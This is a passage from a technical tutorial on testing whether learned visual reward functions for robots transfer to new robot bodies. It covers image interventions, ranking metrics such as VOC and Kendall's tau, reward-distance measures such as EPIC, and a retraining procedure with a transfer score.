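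Consider three simple rewards, each running from −1 at the start to 0 at the finish. The first depends on the blocks' positions relative to the zone, which it locates by its place in the picture. The third depends on how close the robot is to its usual finishing position. The second depends on c, the percentage of the zone where no pink is visible:

r = −(1 − c/40)²

When the task is complete, the blocks hide 30% of the zone and the robot hides 10%, so c is 40 and the reward is 0. A robot parked fully inside an empty zone hides 20%, so c is 20 and the reward is −0.25. Recolouring the zone removes all the pink, so c is 100 and the reward is −2.25.

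The next table compares these predictions with an encoder's rewards. All the numbers are invented.

| Image | Prediction: blocks | Prediction: covered pink | Prediction: robot's position | Encoder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Finish | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Start, zone recoloured green | −1 | −2.25 | −1 | −2.15 |
| Finish, zone recoloured green | 0 | −2.25 | 0 | −2.05 |
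| Start, new background | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.15 |
| Finish, new background | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Start, robot erased | −1 | −1 | None | −1.02 |
| Finish, robot erased | 0 | −0.06 | None | −0.10 |
| Robot in the zone, blocks outside | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.30 |

The new background lowers the start and finish rewards by about 0.15 each, but the gap between them hardly changes (0.98 before and 0.99 after), so this change is harmless. Erasing the robot leaves a gap of 0.92. The encoder can evidently recognise the finished blocks without the robot, which suggests that the robot's position is not the main cue.

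Recolouring the zone shrinks the gap from 0.98 to 0.10. A legitimate reward that uses the colour to find the zone and then checks whether the blocks are inside it would also fail here, so the result doesn't show that the encoder responds to the pink and ignores the blocks.

The last row shows that covered pink is the best of the three explanations in this example. No block has moved, so any reward based on the blocks should stay at −1. The encoder gives −0.30, close to the −0.25 that covered pink predicts. Another check would be to lay a grey sheet over 40% of the empty zone. Covered pink predicts a reward of 0 for that picture, and the other two predict −1.

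Testers should first run these interventions on a training body, such as the medium stick. If the medium stick and the gripper produce the same pattern, the encoder probably learned the shortcut during training, and the shortcut is what transferred to the gripper.

XIRL's training already shifted hues by up to a tenth of the colour wheel, so replacing pink with a neighbouring shade would test little. Green lies well outside that range. A green as bright as the original pink would test only whether the reward depends on hue, and one as bright as the background would test whether it depends on contrast.

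### Are the edited pictures a fair test?

A low reward for an edited image may only mean that the image is unlike anything in training. No X-MAGICAL demonstration shows the sweeping task without a robot. If erasing the robot had reduced the finished image's reward to −0.8, the encoder might have depended on the robot, or it might only have handled an unfamiliar image poorly.

Editing software introduces its own errors. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022) presents WHIRL, which erases both the person and the robot from videos and compares how the scene changed. *VIEW* (2024) reports that rewards varied widely with this approach because the filled-in images were inconsistent, and that the robot sometimes earned a high reward without moving the object. *Cloak* (2026) describes other problems, including masks that wrongly include objects as parts of the robot and computer-drawn robots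 that don't match the real background.

Erasing the robot can also remove useful evidence. A gripper's position, for example, may help show whether it is holding an object or is just next to it. In *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023), rewards transferred better across bodies when the method kept a simplified, body-neutral picture of the hand or robot than when it ignored the hand or robot. A moderate drop in performance after erasing the robot therefore doesn't prove that the reward relies on a shortcut.

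Edited images are a weaker test of a reward model that has already trained on similar edits. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on edits that preserved progress, such as a new background or a different colour on an irrelevant object, and on edits that made the attempt invalid, such as replacing the target or showing an empty grasp. On progress-preserving edits to new recordings, the correlation between predicted and true order was 0.906, rising to 0.958 when the model also received frames from the original recording.

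Those extra frames show the unedited scene at matching stages of the task, so the higher figure partly measures how well the model can use them as a reference. An earlier model, without the new training on edits, scored 0.939, which is higher than the new model's score without the extra frames. The measure also checks only the order of scores within an edited video, so a background that lowered every score equally would not change the result.

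A simulator stores the positions of the robot and the blocks, so a better approach there is to change those positions and render the scene again with the usual program. A tester can move the gripper into the zone and return the blocks to their starting row, and the new image will have no smudges or badly cut edges. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) uses paired simulated scenes in a similar way to find which irrelevant changes alter a policy's actions. Luo and colleagues compute a reward from re-rendered frames, as a later section explains.

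Re-rendering removes the editing faults, but a scene without a robot is still unfamiliar to the learned reward. Moving the robot to an empty corner is often better than deleting it, because the picture keeps all the usual objects and the corner can be one that robots visited in the demonstrations. The tester can also delete the robot from scenes at every stage of the task. If the reward falls by a similar amount each time and still ranks the stages correctly, the robot's absence has lowered the reward without obscuring progress.

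Real recordings have no stored state to redraw, but a tester can often rearrange the scene by hand. For X-REAL's pen task, the tester could place the five pens in the second cup, take the hand or tool out of view and film from the original camera position. Covering the table with a coloured cloth would test the background. The equivalent of the parked robot would be holding the tongs over the second cup while all the pens are still on the table.

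## Scoring a reward on recorded trajectories

Changing one picture at a time can reveal what a reward depends on. A tester can also run the reward over whole recordings of the held-out body and compare its scores with what happened. This needs no reinforcement learning, so researchers usually do it before they train a policy. There are four common measures, and a reward can do very well on one and badly on another.

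### Four measures

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a reward's scores correlate with time in successful videos, so a reward that rises steadily gets close to 1. Some researchers correlate only the ranks of the scores. In Robometer's evaluation, Liang and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also depends on how evenly the score rises. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1 over four frames have a rank correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of 0.78.

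Kendall's tau can compare whole recordings. With n recordings, let C be the number of pairs that the reward puts in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. Then

τ_a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

and tied pairs count towards neither C nor D. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues compared final scores with the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. Other researchers calculate tau over the frames of one video, as in the AnyviewMeter tests. A high tau of that kind on successful videos tells us as little about failures as VOC does.

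Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. If there are no ties and the accuracy is a, Kendall's tau is 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 85% corresponds to a tau of 0.70.

Success-failure separation is the average final score of successes minus that of failures. If all successes end at 0.51 and all failures at 0.50, the ranking is perfect but the separation is only 0.01, so a little noise could hide the difference.

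Suppose the gripper makes four attempts that leave three, two, one and no blocks in the zone, and a reward gives them final scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the accuracy is 83%. The one success scores 0.9 and the failures average 0.5, so the separation is 0.4.

### A reward that only reads the clock

The reward r = t/T, where t is the current frame number and T is the number of frames in the video, ignores the images. Because it increases with every frame, its VOC is exactly 1, the highest possible score, for every body and camera. It therefore transfers perfectly by this measure.

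A policy can't learn anything from it. In an episode of fixed length, the rewards add up to

Σ_t t/T = (T + 1)/2

In X-MAGICAL, the clock's total reward is 25.5 for the long stick's 50-step episodes and 50.5 for the other bodies' 100-step episodes, whether the robot sweeps up every block or none. Rewarding the change in score at each step doesn't help, because the change is always 1/T. If finishing the task ended the episode early, the clock would be harmful, since a policy could collect more reward by delaying the finish.

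The survey of reward models by Liang and colleagues includes this clock as a control in its benchmark of real-robot videos. The benchmark also marks the moments when a robot lost progress, for example by dropping an object. An F1 score measures how well decreases in the reward match these moments, and it is high only if the reward detects most of them and raises few false alarms.

| Reward | VOC | Tau across recordings | F1 for falls |
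|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

The clock has the highest VOC in the benchmark, but its tau is 0 because it gives every video the same final score. Among the real models, RoboReward-4B has a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut, but its F1 for falls is only about a quarter of VLAC-Cut's. This is partly because RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

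None of these models tracks only elapsed time, but nearly two thirds of them followed it more closely than the state of the task in most videos where the robot lost progress or never finished. This isn't surprising given how developers train such models. For example, Robometer's target for each frame of a successful demonstration is t/T, the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, so its VOC partly measures how well it reproduces its own training labels.

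Comparing VOC between bodies can also be misleading. Suppose a long stick pushes all three blocks into the zone together when a tenth of the video remains. The ground-truth reward then jumps from 0 to 1, and its correlation with time is about √(3 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.52. If a short stick delivers the blocks one at a time and at even intervals, the correlation is about 0.97. The reward is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the bodies' strategies. A tester should calculate the ground truth's own VOC for each body before treating a drop in the learned reward's VOC as a failure to transfer.

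### Reversed, frozen and rewound clips

Tu and colleagues faced the clock problem when they tested AnyviewMeter on a real arm. Their progress labels rose in a straight line until 95% of the way through each demonstration, so a model could have fitted them by counting frames. To prevent this, they altered many training clips and made each label follow the frame shown. They reversed clips with a probability of 0.5. Freezing a clip near the end and jumping back four to ten frames before resuming each had a probability of 0.2.

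They then made four versions of each of the 46 test demonstrations: normal, reversed, frozen three quarters of the way through, and rewound by six frames at the 60% mark. The reversed clips separated the models most. On these clips, a reward that only tracked elapsed time would have a tau close to −1. The original Robometer had a tau of 0.32 to 0.53, depending on the task, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.90 to 0.93 for AnyviewMeter.

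Tau is much less useful on the frozen clips. If a 32-frame clip freezes at frame 24, its last nine frames are identical, and 36 of its 496 pairs are tied. Even a perfect reward can score no more than 460/496, or 0.93. The clock also scores 0.93, because it puts all the other pairs in the right order. It does nearly as well on a clip that jumps back six frames, with a tau of about 0.90. The size of the error is more informative. On the frozen clip, the clock ends at 1 although true progress stopped at about 0.75. Tu and colleagues also report this error. Averaged over the four versions, it was 0.160 for the original Robometer, 0.103 after fine-tuning and 0.081 for AnyviewMeter.

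Reversal is a good test for models that receive a whole video, but it can't test XIRL. XIRL scores each image on its own, so reversing a clip just reverses the order of its scores. A reward based on the robot's height would also pass, since the robot's path runs backwards along with the blocks. Reversed clips can also show impossible events, such as blocks leaving the zone to follow a retreating stick.

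Recordings of real setbacks make a better test, because the setbacks happen forwards in time. In one video from the Singapore benchmark, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Of the nine models whose scores the survey plots, five lowered their score when the shelf fell. VLAC-Cut ended with a higher score than before the fall, although it has one of the better F1 scores in the table. Zhang and colleagues also argue that demonstrations that progress steadily to success can't show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time, and that tests need failures, reversals and plateaus.

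### Robometer's correlation and its ranking

Two of Robometer's experiments show how much VOC and ranking can disagree. In the first, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and its base model, Qwen3-VL, on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections. They fine-tuned each model either fully or with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added weights.

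| Model | VOC | Tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, full fine-tuning | 0.727 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL, LoRA | 0.701 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| Robometer, no fine-tuning | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Robometer, full fine-tuning | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.302 |
| Robometer, LoRA | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.271 |

The fully fine-tuned base model does better on VOC than Robometer without fine-tuning, but it barely ranks attempts, and its final scores average only 0.008 higher for successes than for failures. It has learned how scores should rise during a video but not what score a failed attempt should end with.

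The second experiment added parts of Robometer's training one at a time. The first version learned only to predict progress. The second also learned preferences by predicting which of two videos better fulfilled an instruction. In its training pairs, the worse video was a rewound clip or a video of another task. The third version also trained on failed attempts. The researchers tested all three on the new recordings described earlier. They also trained a separate set of models on simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, and tested them on other LIBERO tasks.

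| Training | New recordings: VOC | Tau | Success minus failure | LIBERO: VOC | Tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On the new recordings, tau doubled and the separation quadrupled while VOC hardly moved. On LIBERO, adding preferences improved the ranking and lowered VOC.

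The LIBERO versions also provide some of the best evidence for testing on recordings. Liang and colleagues used them as rewards to train policies on two unseen tasks, with five seeds each. The version with the best ranking also trained policies fastest, needing two to four times less experience than a success-only reward. The evidence is narrow, however. The researchers used the same robot throughout and chose the two tasks because a success-only reward eventually solves them.

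Even VOC sometimes agrees with the results of policy training. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how far apart two frames of a video are, giving a negative number if the second frame came earlier. The reward for each step is the predicted distance from one frame to the next. On successful videos it had not been trained on, TimeRewarder had a higher VOC than the two other models compared. Policies trained with its reward plus a signal for success also did better than those trained with the other learned rewards on nine of ten simulated tasks.

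When Liu and colleagues left out the reversed frame pairs, policy performance dropped sharply on two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model scored those failures too highly. A VOC test contains no failed grasps, so it could easily have missed this problem.

### A better tau and a worse policy

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) ran the most relevant test of transfer between bodies in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They held out the medium stick body in X-MAGICAL and compared each reward's scores on recordings with the results of the policy trained on that reward.

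XIRL normally learns only from successes. To make demonstrations of mixed quality, the researchers took policies trained on the ground-truth reward and made some of their actions random. This gave 200 training recordings and 400 test recordings for each body, split evenly by the number of blocks that reached the zone. They then compared six rewards:

- XIRL trained only on successful demonstrations.
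- XIRL Mixed, trained on the mixed recordings. Its goal embedding still came from images of the finished task.
- A goal classifier, which learned to tell images of the finished task from other images.
- X-RLHF, which learned a score directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of recordings. The ground-truth reward stood in for a human judge.
- XTriplets, which learned an encoder from rankings of three recordings at a time.
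- XIRL-Buckets, which sorted the mixed recordings into 18 groups by quality and applied XIRL's training objective only within each group.

Each reward was used to score the 400 test recordings of the medium stick and then to train policies for that stick with five seeds. Tau and accuracy compare the total learned reward with the total true reward of each recording.

| Reward | Tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policy for the medium stick |
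|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| XIRL, successes only | 0.78 | 84% | Best |
| XIRL Mixed | 0.61 | 75% | Collapsed |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Good, slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Unclear |

XIRL Mixed ranked the recordings better than XIRL-Buckets, but the policy trained with it couldn't get a single block close to the zone. The policy trained with XIRL-Buckets was nearly as good as X-RLHF's. XTriplets is harder to use as evidence, because the paper describes its policy as poor in one place and as far better than XIRL Mixed's in another.

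Tau was of some use in this experiment, since the two rewards with the highest values both trained good policies, but it failed to distinguish the rewards in the middle. The paper gives one tau for each reward and no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers trained the encoder again, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.52 may be partly chance. But the policies trained with those two rewards differed so much that a small gap in either direction would have been a poor guide.

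On the three bodies in its training set, XIRL Mixed had a tau of 0.57 (gripper), 0.69 (long stick) and 0.57 (short stick). The average is 0.61, the same as on the held-out medium stick. Mattson and colleagues point out that almost all of the rewards score barely lower on the unseen body. By the usual comparison of familiar and new bodies, XIRL Mixed transferred perfectly, even though nobody could have used it to train the medium stick.

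This doesn't show that the change of body caused the collapse, because the researchers trained policies only for the medium stick. The same reward might have failed just as badly on the gripper, in which case the reward transferred well but was bad to begin with.

### Why a policy finds the mistakes

Mattson and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how XIRL trains its encoder. Cycle-consistency matches moments across videos, and with mixed recordings it tends to match the end of a failure with the end of a success. The encoder then places images of failed endings close to the goal embedding, so they receive a high reward. In one failed recording, XIRL Mixed's score jumped although no block had reached the zone. XIRL-Buckets avoids most of these false matches because it only compares recordings of similar quality.

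If the reward is high for even one kind of failed ending, a policy can find that ending and stay there for the rest of the episode. Tau stays high anyway because the reward scores many other moments in the recordings sensibly.

A learned reward can have low error on test data even though a policy trained on it scores poorly under the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) calls this failure reward misidentification and demonstrates it on three simulated tasks, using rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

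| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad policy trained on it than to the good policy trained on the true reward, so poor exploration doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

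The feeding task shows how the error arises. Nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions was almost as good a guide as the distance. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectory, so they couldn't reveal the error.

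These rewards were learned from lists of positions and velocities, and the robot didn't change. Images and a new body introduce more cues that a learned reward can confuse with each other, and more unfamiliar states in which those cues can stop occurring together.

A short calculation shows why low average error is such weak protection. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the frames of the test recordings. If one kind of state makes up a share p of those frames, the average limits the error in that state only to

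|r̂(s) − r(s)| ≤ ε/p

In the invented example, the scoop parks on top of the empty goal zone. If parked scoops appear in 0.1% of the test frames, an average error of 0.005 allows an error of up to 5 in that state, which is the whole difference between an untouched task and a finished one. A policy that parks spends nearly the entire episode in the state where the reward is wrong, so its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, can be as large as the task allows even when ε is small.

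If the state never appears in the recordings, p is 0 and the average sets no limit. This is more likely with a new body, because it can reach states that the recorded bodies could not. More test recordings of the same kind would make the estimate of ε more precise but would not fix the problem.

### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to measure how far the learned reward is from the ground-truth reward as a function. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, since rewards with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 2 changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving between states:

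R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the robot from state s to s′, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, each bonus cancels against the next, so the best policy stays the same. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a useful distance should treat rewards that differ only by these bonuses as equivalent.

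Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance of this kind, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for actions and states drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If we substitute a shaped reward into this formula, all the Φ terms cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

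EPIC has stronger support than tau. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of the best policy for the learned reward. In their experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform, including in environments other than those used to learn the reward.

EPIC has a weakness in that it pairs states at random. In X-MAGICAL, it would evaluate the reward for a step that begins with the blocks in their starting row and ends with all three in the zone. No robot can do that in one step, and a reward learned from videos may produce meaningless values for transitions unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws the next states from a model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

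DARD's result therefore depends on the body. A long stick can push three blocks forward in one step and a short stick often can't, so the distance between the same two rewards may differ for the two sticks. A tester would need to recalculate the distance for every held-out body, using that body's dynamics.

*STARC* (2023) argues that DARD comes with no proof that a small distance keeps regret small, and that impossible transitions can still affect it. The STARC distances also ignore differences in how rewards divide their value among the possible results of an action. Whether these differences are harmless depends on the body, as an invented example shows.

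Suppose a robot with a stick delivers a block on half of its pushes. Reward A is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a miss, while reward B is 0.5 either way, so a push averages 0.5 under both. If the robot has an alternative worth 0.6 under both rewards, it should choose the alternative under either one. Now replace the stick with a gripper whose pushes work 90% of the time. A push then averages 0.9 under reward A, which is better than the alternative, but still 0.5 under reward B, which is worse. The two rewards are equivalent for the stick but lead to different behaviour with the gripper, so a distance of zero between rewards on a training body does not guarantee that they will be equivalent on a new one.

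All these distances require the true reward for many transitions. A simulator can supply it, and X-MAGICAL could also render the image that XIRL needs for each state. On a real robot, people would have to judge every transition, so scoring recordings is usually more practical.

### What to use recordings for

Scores on recordings are most useful for rejecting rewards. Computing them takes one pass of the network over some video, far less computation than training a policy. A version of ReWiND trained on LIBERO had a tau of −0.14, which means it ranked attempts worse than chance, so it would make little sense to spend robot time on it.

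The threshold for rejection should be low, however. A minimum tau of 0.6 would have kept XIRL Mixed and rejected XIRL-Buckets. It is safer to reject only rewards that do no better than a control, such as the clock or a generic image encoder, and to train a policy with each of the rest.

The recordings need to include failures and partial successes by the held-out body. Some of the failures should be near misses, since a test with only easy failures can miss serious errors in the reward. If a new body has no recorded failures yet, researchers can produce them by adding random actions to a competent policy, as Mattson and colleagues do, or by having a person steer the robot badly on purpose. A familiar body should attempt the same tasks for comparison.

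Sometimes a reward is used only to pick good recordings out of a large collection, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The task is then to rank recordings, which tau measures directly. In the Singapore benchmark, the tenth of the videos that RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth, even though RoboReward detected very few falls.

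## Training a new policy on the transferred reward

XIRL Mixed ranked recordings of the medium stick fairly well, but the policy trained on its reward couldn't bring a single block near the zone. The retraining test is therefore needed to find out whether a new body can learn from a reward by training that body on it.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes an early form of this test in simulation. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations, changed the environment, and then trained a new policy on the reward. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and the right side during the test. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant had to run forwards, and the researchers shrank and disabled two of its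 front legs before the test.

A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the disabled one and didn't move it forwards. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130.3. It turned the ant to face the direction of travel and crawled on the two hind legs, whereas the healthy ant ran sideways. The learned reward had evidently captured something about the task separate from the original way of moving. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward scored much higher, at 315.5. All three scores are averages over five runs.

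Part of that shortfall may not come from the missing legs. In a separate benchmark, a healthy ant trained with the same kind of reward scored 1,089, while the expert that provided the demonstrations scored 1,538. To measure the loss from the change of body alone, Fu and colleagues would have needed a reward learned from demonstrations by the disabled ant. This comparison, called the same-body reference, is now an essential part of the test.

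Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains two networks against each other. One is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and its output supplies the reward. The other is the policy, which learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks in the same way but doesn't produce a reusable reward. Once the policy matches the expert, GAIL's ideal classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so a new robot couldn't learn anything from it.

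### How a reward absorbs the robot it came from

Demonstrations never determine a reward completely, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. In particular, the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged, so a method that sees only the best policy's behaviour can't tell whether its reward includes such a bonus. This is harmless until the robot changes. If the reward takes the state and the action as inputs, it has to express the bonus through T(s, a), the state in which the training robot lands after taking action a:

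r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The formula now contains the training robot's dynamics.

Suppose a robot moves along a track with positions 0 to 3. Reaching position 3 earns a true reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let Φ be the position number and γ be 1. On the training robot, the command "forward" adds 1 to the position and "back" subtracts 1, with a wall at position 0.

| Position | Command | Training robot lands on | True reward | Learned reward |
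|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | Back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Forward | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | Back | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Forward | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | Back | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The training robot does best by always driving forward, under either reward. If a new robot's motors are fitted the other way round, "forward" moves it towards 0. Starting from position 1, a robot that commands "forward" for ten steps hits the wall and keeps pushing against it, but the learned reward gives it 10. A robot that reaches the goal by commanding "back" twice gets −2. The learned reward was faultless on the training robot, but it would train the new one to do the opposite of the task. A reward that gives 1 for being at position 3 would work for both robots.

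Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. They proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and gives the best policy in training. The proof requires a condition on how states are connected in the training environment. They also proved the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

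AIRL puts this into practice by splitting the classifier's score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part, h, absorbs the shaping, and the researchers keep only g as the reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g should match the true reward up to a constant.

In the maze, AIRL's reward reliably led the point to the goal only when it took state alone as input. A version that also took actions as input favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. But on the healthy ant, the version with actions did somewhat better, at 1,239 against 1,089, so a tester who checked only the original robot would have preferred the kind of reward that failed in the changed maze.

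XIRL's reward takes an image and no action, so it can't fail in quite this way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will transfer. The proof assumes that the states stay the same and only the way the robot moves between them changes, whereas a gripper produces images that no stick could. The theorem also requires a reward that already gives the best policy in training, and nothing in XIRL's training objective ensures that.

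### The procedure

A retraining test on a held-out body has five steps:

1. Learn the reward from the other bodies and freeze all of it, including XIRL's goal embedding and scale κ.
2. Fix the learning algorithm, its settings, the episode length, the number of training steps and the rule for choosing the final policy.
3. Train a policy for the new body from a random start, using only the frozen reward.
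4. Score the final policy with the ground-truth reward in fresh episodes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the comparison rewards below.

| Reward used to train the new body | Where it comes from | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred reward | Videos of other bodies | The result under test |
| Same-body reference | Videos of the new body | How well the method does without a change of body |
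| Control reward | A simple rule or a generic encoder | How much success needs no transfer |
| Ground-truth reward | The simulator | Whether this algorithm and budget can train this body |

Freezing the reward keeps the new body held out. If the reward kept learning during step 3, it would receive images of that body, and a good result would show that the reward can adapt to the body. That may be useful, but it is a different claim from saying that the reward transfers without further training.

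Choosing the final policy by its best evaluation can overstate its success rate. Zakka and colleagues evaluated each policy every 5,000 steps over 50 episodes, which gives 100 evaluations in a full gripper run. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 70% for the whole run, its best evaluation would probably be around 85% by luck alone. Taking the last policy, or averaging the last few evaluations, avoids this.

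The transferred reward and the same-body reference should also learn from the same number of demonstration videos. In X-MAGICAL, the three other bodies together supply three times as many videos as the test body. If the transferred reward learns from all of them, the extra data may hide some of the drop in performance caused by the change of body.

### XIRL's training settings

Zakka and colleagues trained policies on X-MAGICAL with the transferred reward, the same-body reference, several controls and the ground-truth reward. Their settings are a good starting point for a new test, though each makes part of the problem easier.

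The experiments used soft actor-critic to train every policy. This algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward so that the robot keeps exploring. Using one algorithm and one set of networks means that differences between runs come mainly from the reward. Soft actor-critic also makes good use of limited experience by storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. The store held a million steps, more than any policy was allowed in training. A frozen reward suits this method because the stored scores never go out of date. An algorithm that discards old experience might need a more informative reward to reach the same result. Soft actor-critic also adjusted the weight of the exploration bonus during training, which helps when rewards differ in scale. With a fixed weight, a control reward with very small values could fail just because the bonus outweighed it.

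The policy receives exact positions from the simulator, so only the reward depends on interpreting images of the unfamiliar body. At each step, the policy's input is 16 numbers for the current moment and 16 for each of the two previous moments, covering about 0.3 seconds in total. This setup isolates the reward's contribution, but it also means the policy doesn't have to learn to find the blocks in an image and estimate their distance from the zone. A real robot with only a camera would have to learn both, so its success rate could be much lower with the same reward.

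At eight steps per second, the long stick's 50-step episodes last about 6 seconds and the other bodies' 100-step episodes about 12. XIRL's reward is never positive, so a robot that could end an episode early might learn to do so at once to avoid further negative rewards. Fixing the episode length prevents this, so the test can measure whether the reward leads to the finished task. However, the test doesn't show how the reward would work on a robot whose episodes end when it drops something or leaves the workspace.

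The training budgets range from 75,000 steps for the long stick to 500,000 for the short stick and the gripper, or from about 1,500 to 5,000 episodes. Zakka and colleagues set different budgets because the bodies learn at different speeds. This lets a tester compare rewards after each body has had time to learn. But someone must first train a body to find out how long it needs, so the budget should come from runs with the ground-truth reward. If a tester instead extends training until the transferred reward works, the budget has been tuned on the held-out body.

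### A score for transfer

The raw success rate of the new policy mixes up how well the reward transferred, how well the method works in general and how easy the body is to train. A simple score corrects for the last two:

transfer score = (transferred − control) / (same-body − control)

Each term is the average ground-truth result of policies trained on the corresponding reward. The score is 1 if the transferred reward does as well as one learned from the body's own demonstrations, and 0 if it does no better than the control.

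Suppose the gripper's policies sweep an average of 0.72 of the blocks into the zone with the transferred reward, 0.90 with the same-body reward and 0.45 with a control that rewards only the robot's height. The control achieves half the same-body result without rewarding sweeping, so we subtract 0.45 from both of the other results. The transfer score is then (0.72 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.45), or 0.60. The raw ratio, 0.72/0.90 or 0.80, would overstate how much of the reward's value transferred.

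The score depends on the control. If policies trained on features from a generic image encoder reached 0.60, the score against that control would be 0.12/0.30, or 0.40. Both scores are valid, but the first measures what the reward adds to driving upwards, while the second measures what the demonstrations add to ordinary image features. Reports should name the control and give all the raw results alongside the score.

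The score is useless when its denominator, the same-body result minus the control, is near zero. If the same-body result is 0.50 and the control reaches 0.45, a transferred result of 0.53 scores 1.6 and one of 0.43 scores −0.4, although the two results might differ only by chance. If the same-body result falls below the control, the denominator is negative and worse transferred results score higher. With 0.40 for the same-body reward and 0.45 for the control, a poor transferred result of 0.30 scores 3.

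The denominator can be small for two reasons. Both rewards may do very well, for example with a long stick that sweeps up most of the blocks just by driving forwards. The body is then too easy to reveal transfer, and the tester needs a harder task or body. Or both may do badly, in which case the method hasn't been shown to work on this body even with the body's own demonstrations. It makes sense to set a minimum denominator in advance, perhaps 0.20, and to report only the raw results when the denominator falls below it. The minimum should also be well above the variation between seeds, which a later section covers.

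The score can exceed 1 even when the denominator is not close to zero. The transferred reward might be better because videos of several bodies could teach the encoder to ignore the robot's appearance more effectively than videos of one body do. If the two rewards were trained on different amounts of data, though, that difference is the first explanation to check.

### What it means to beat the ground-truth reward

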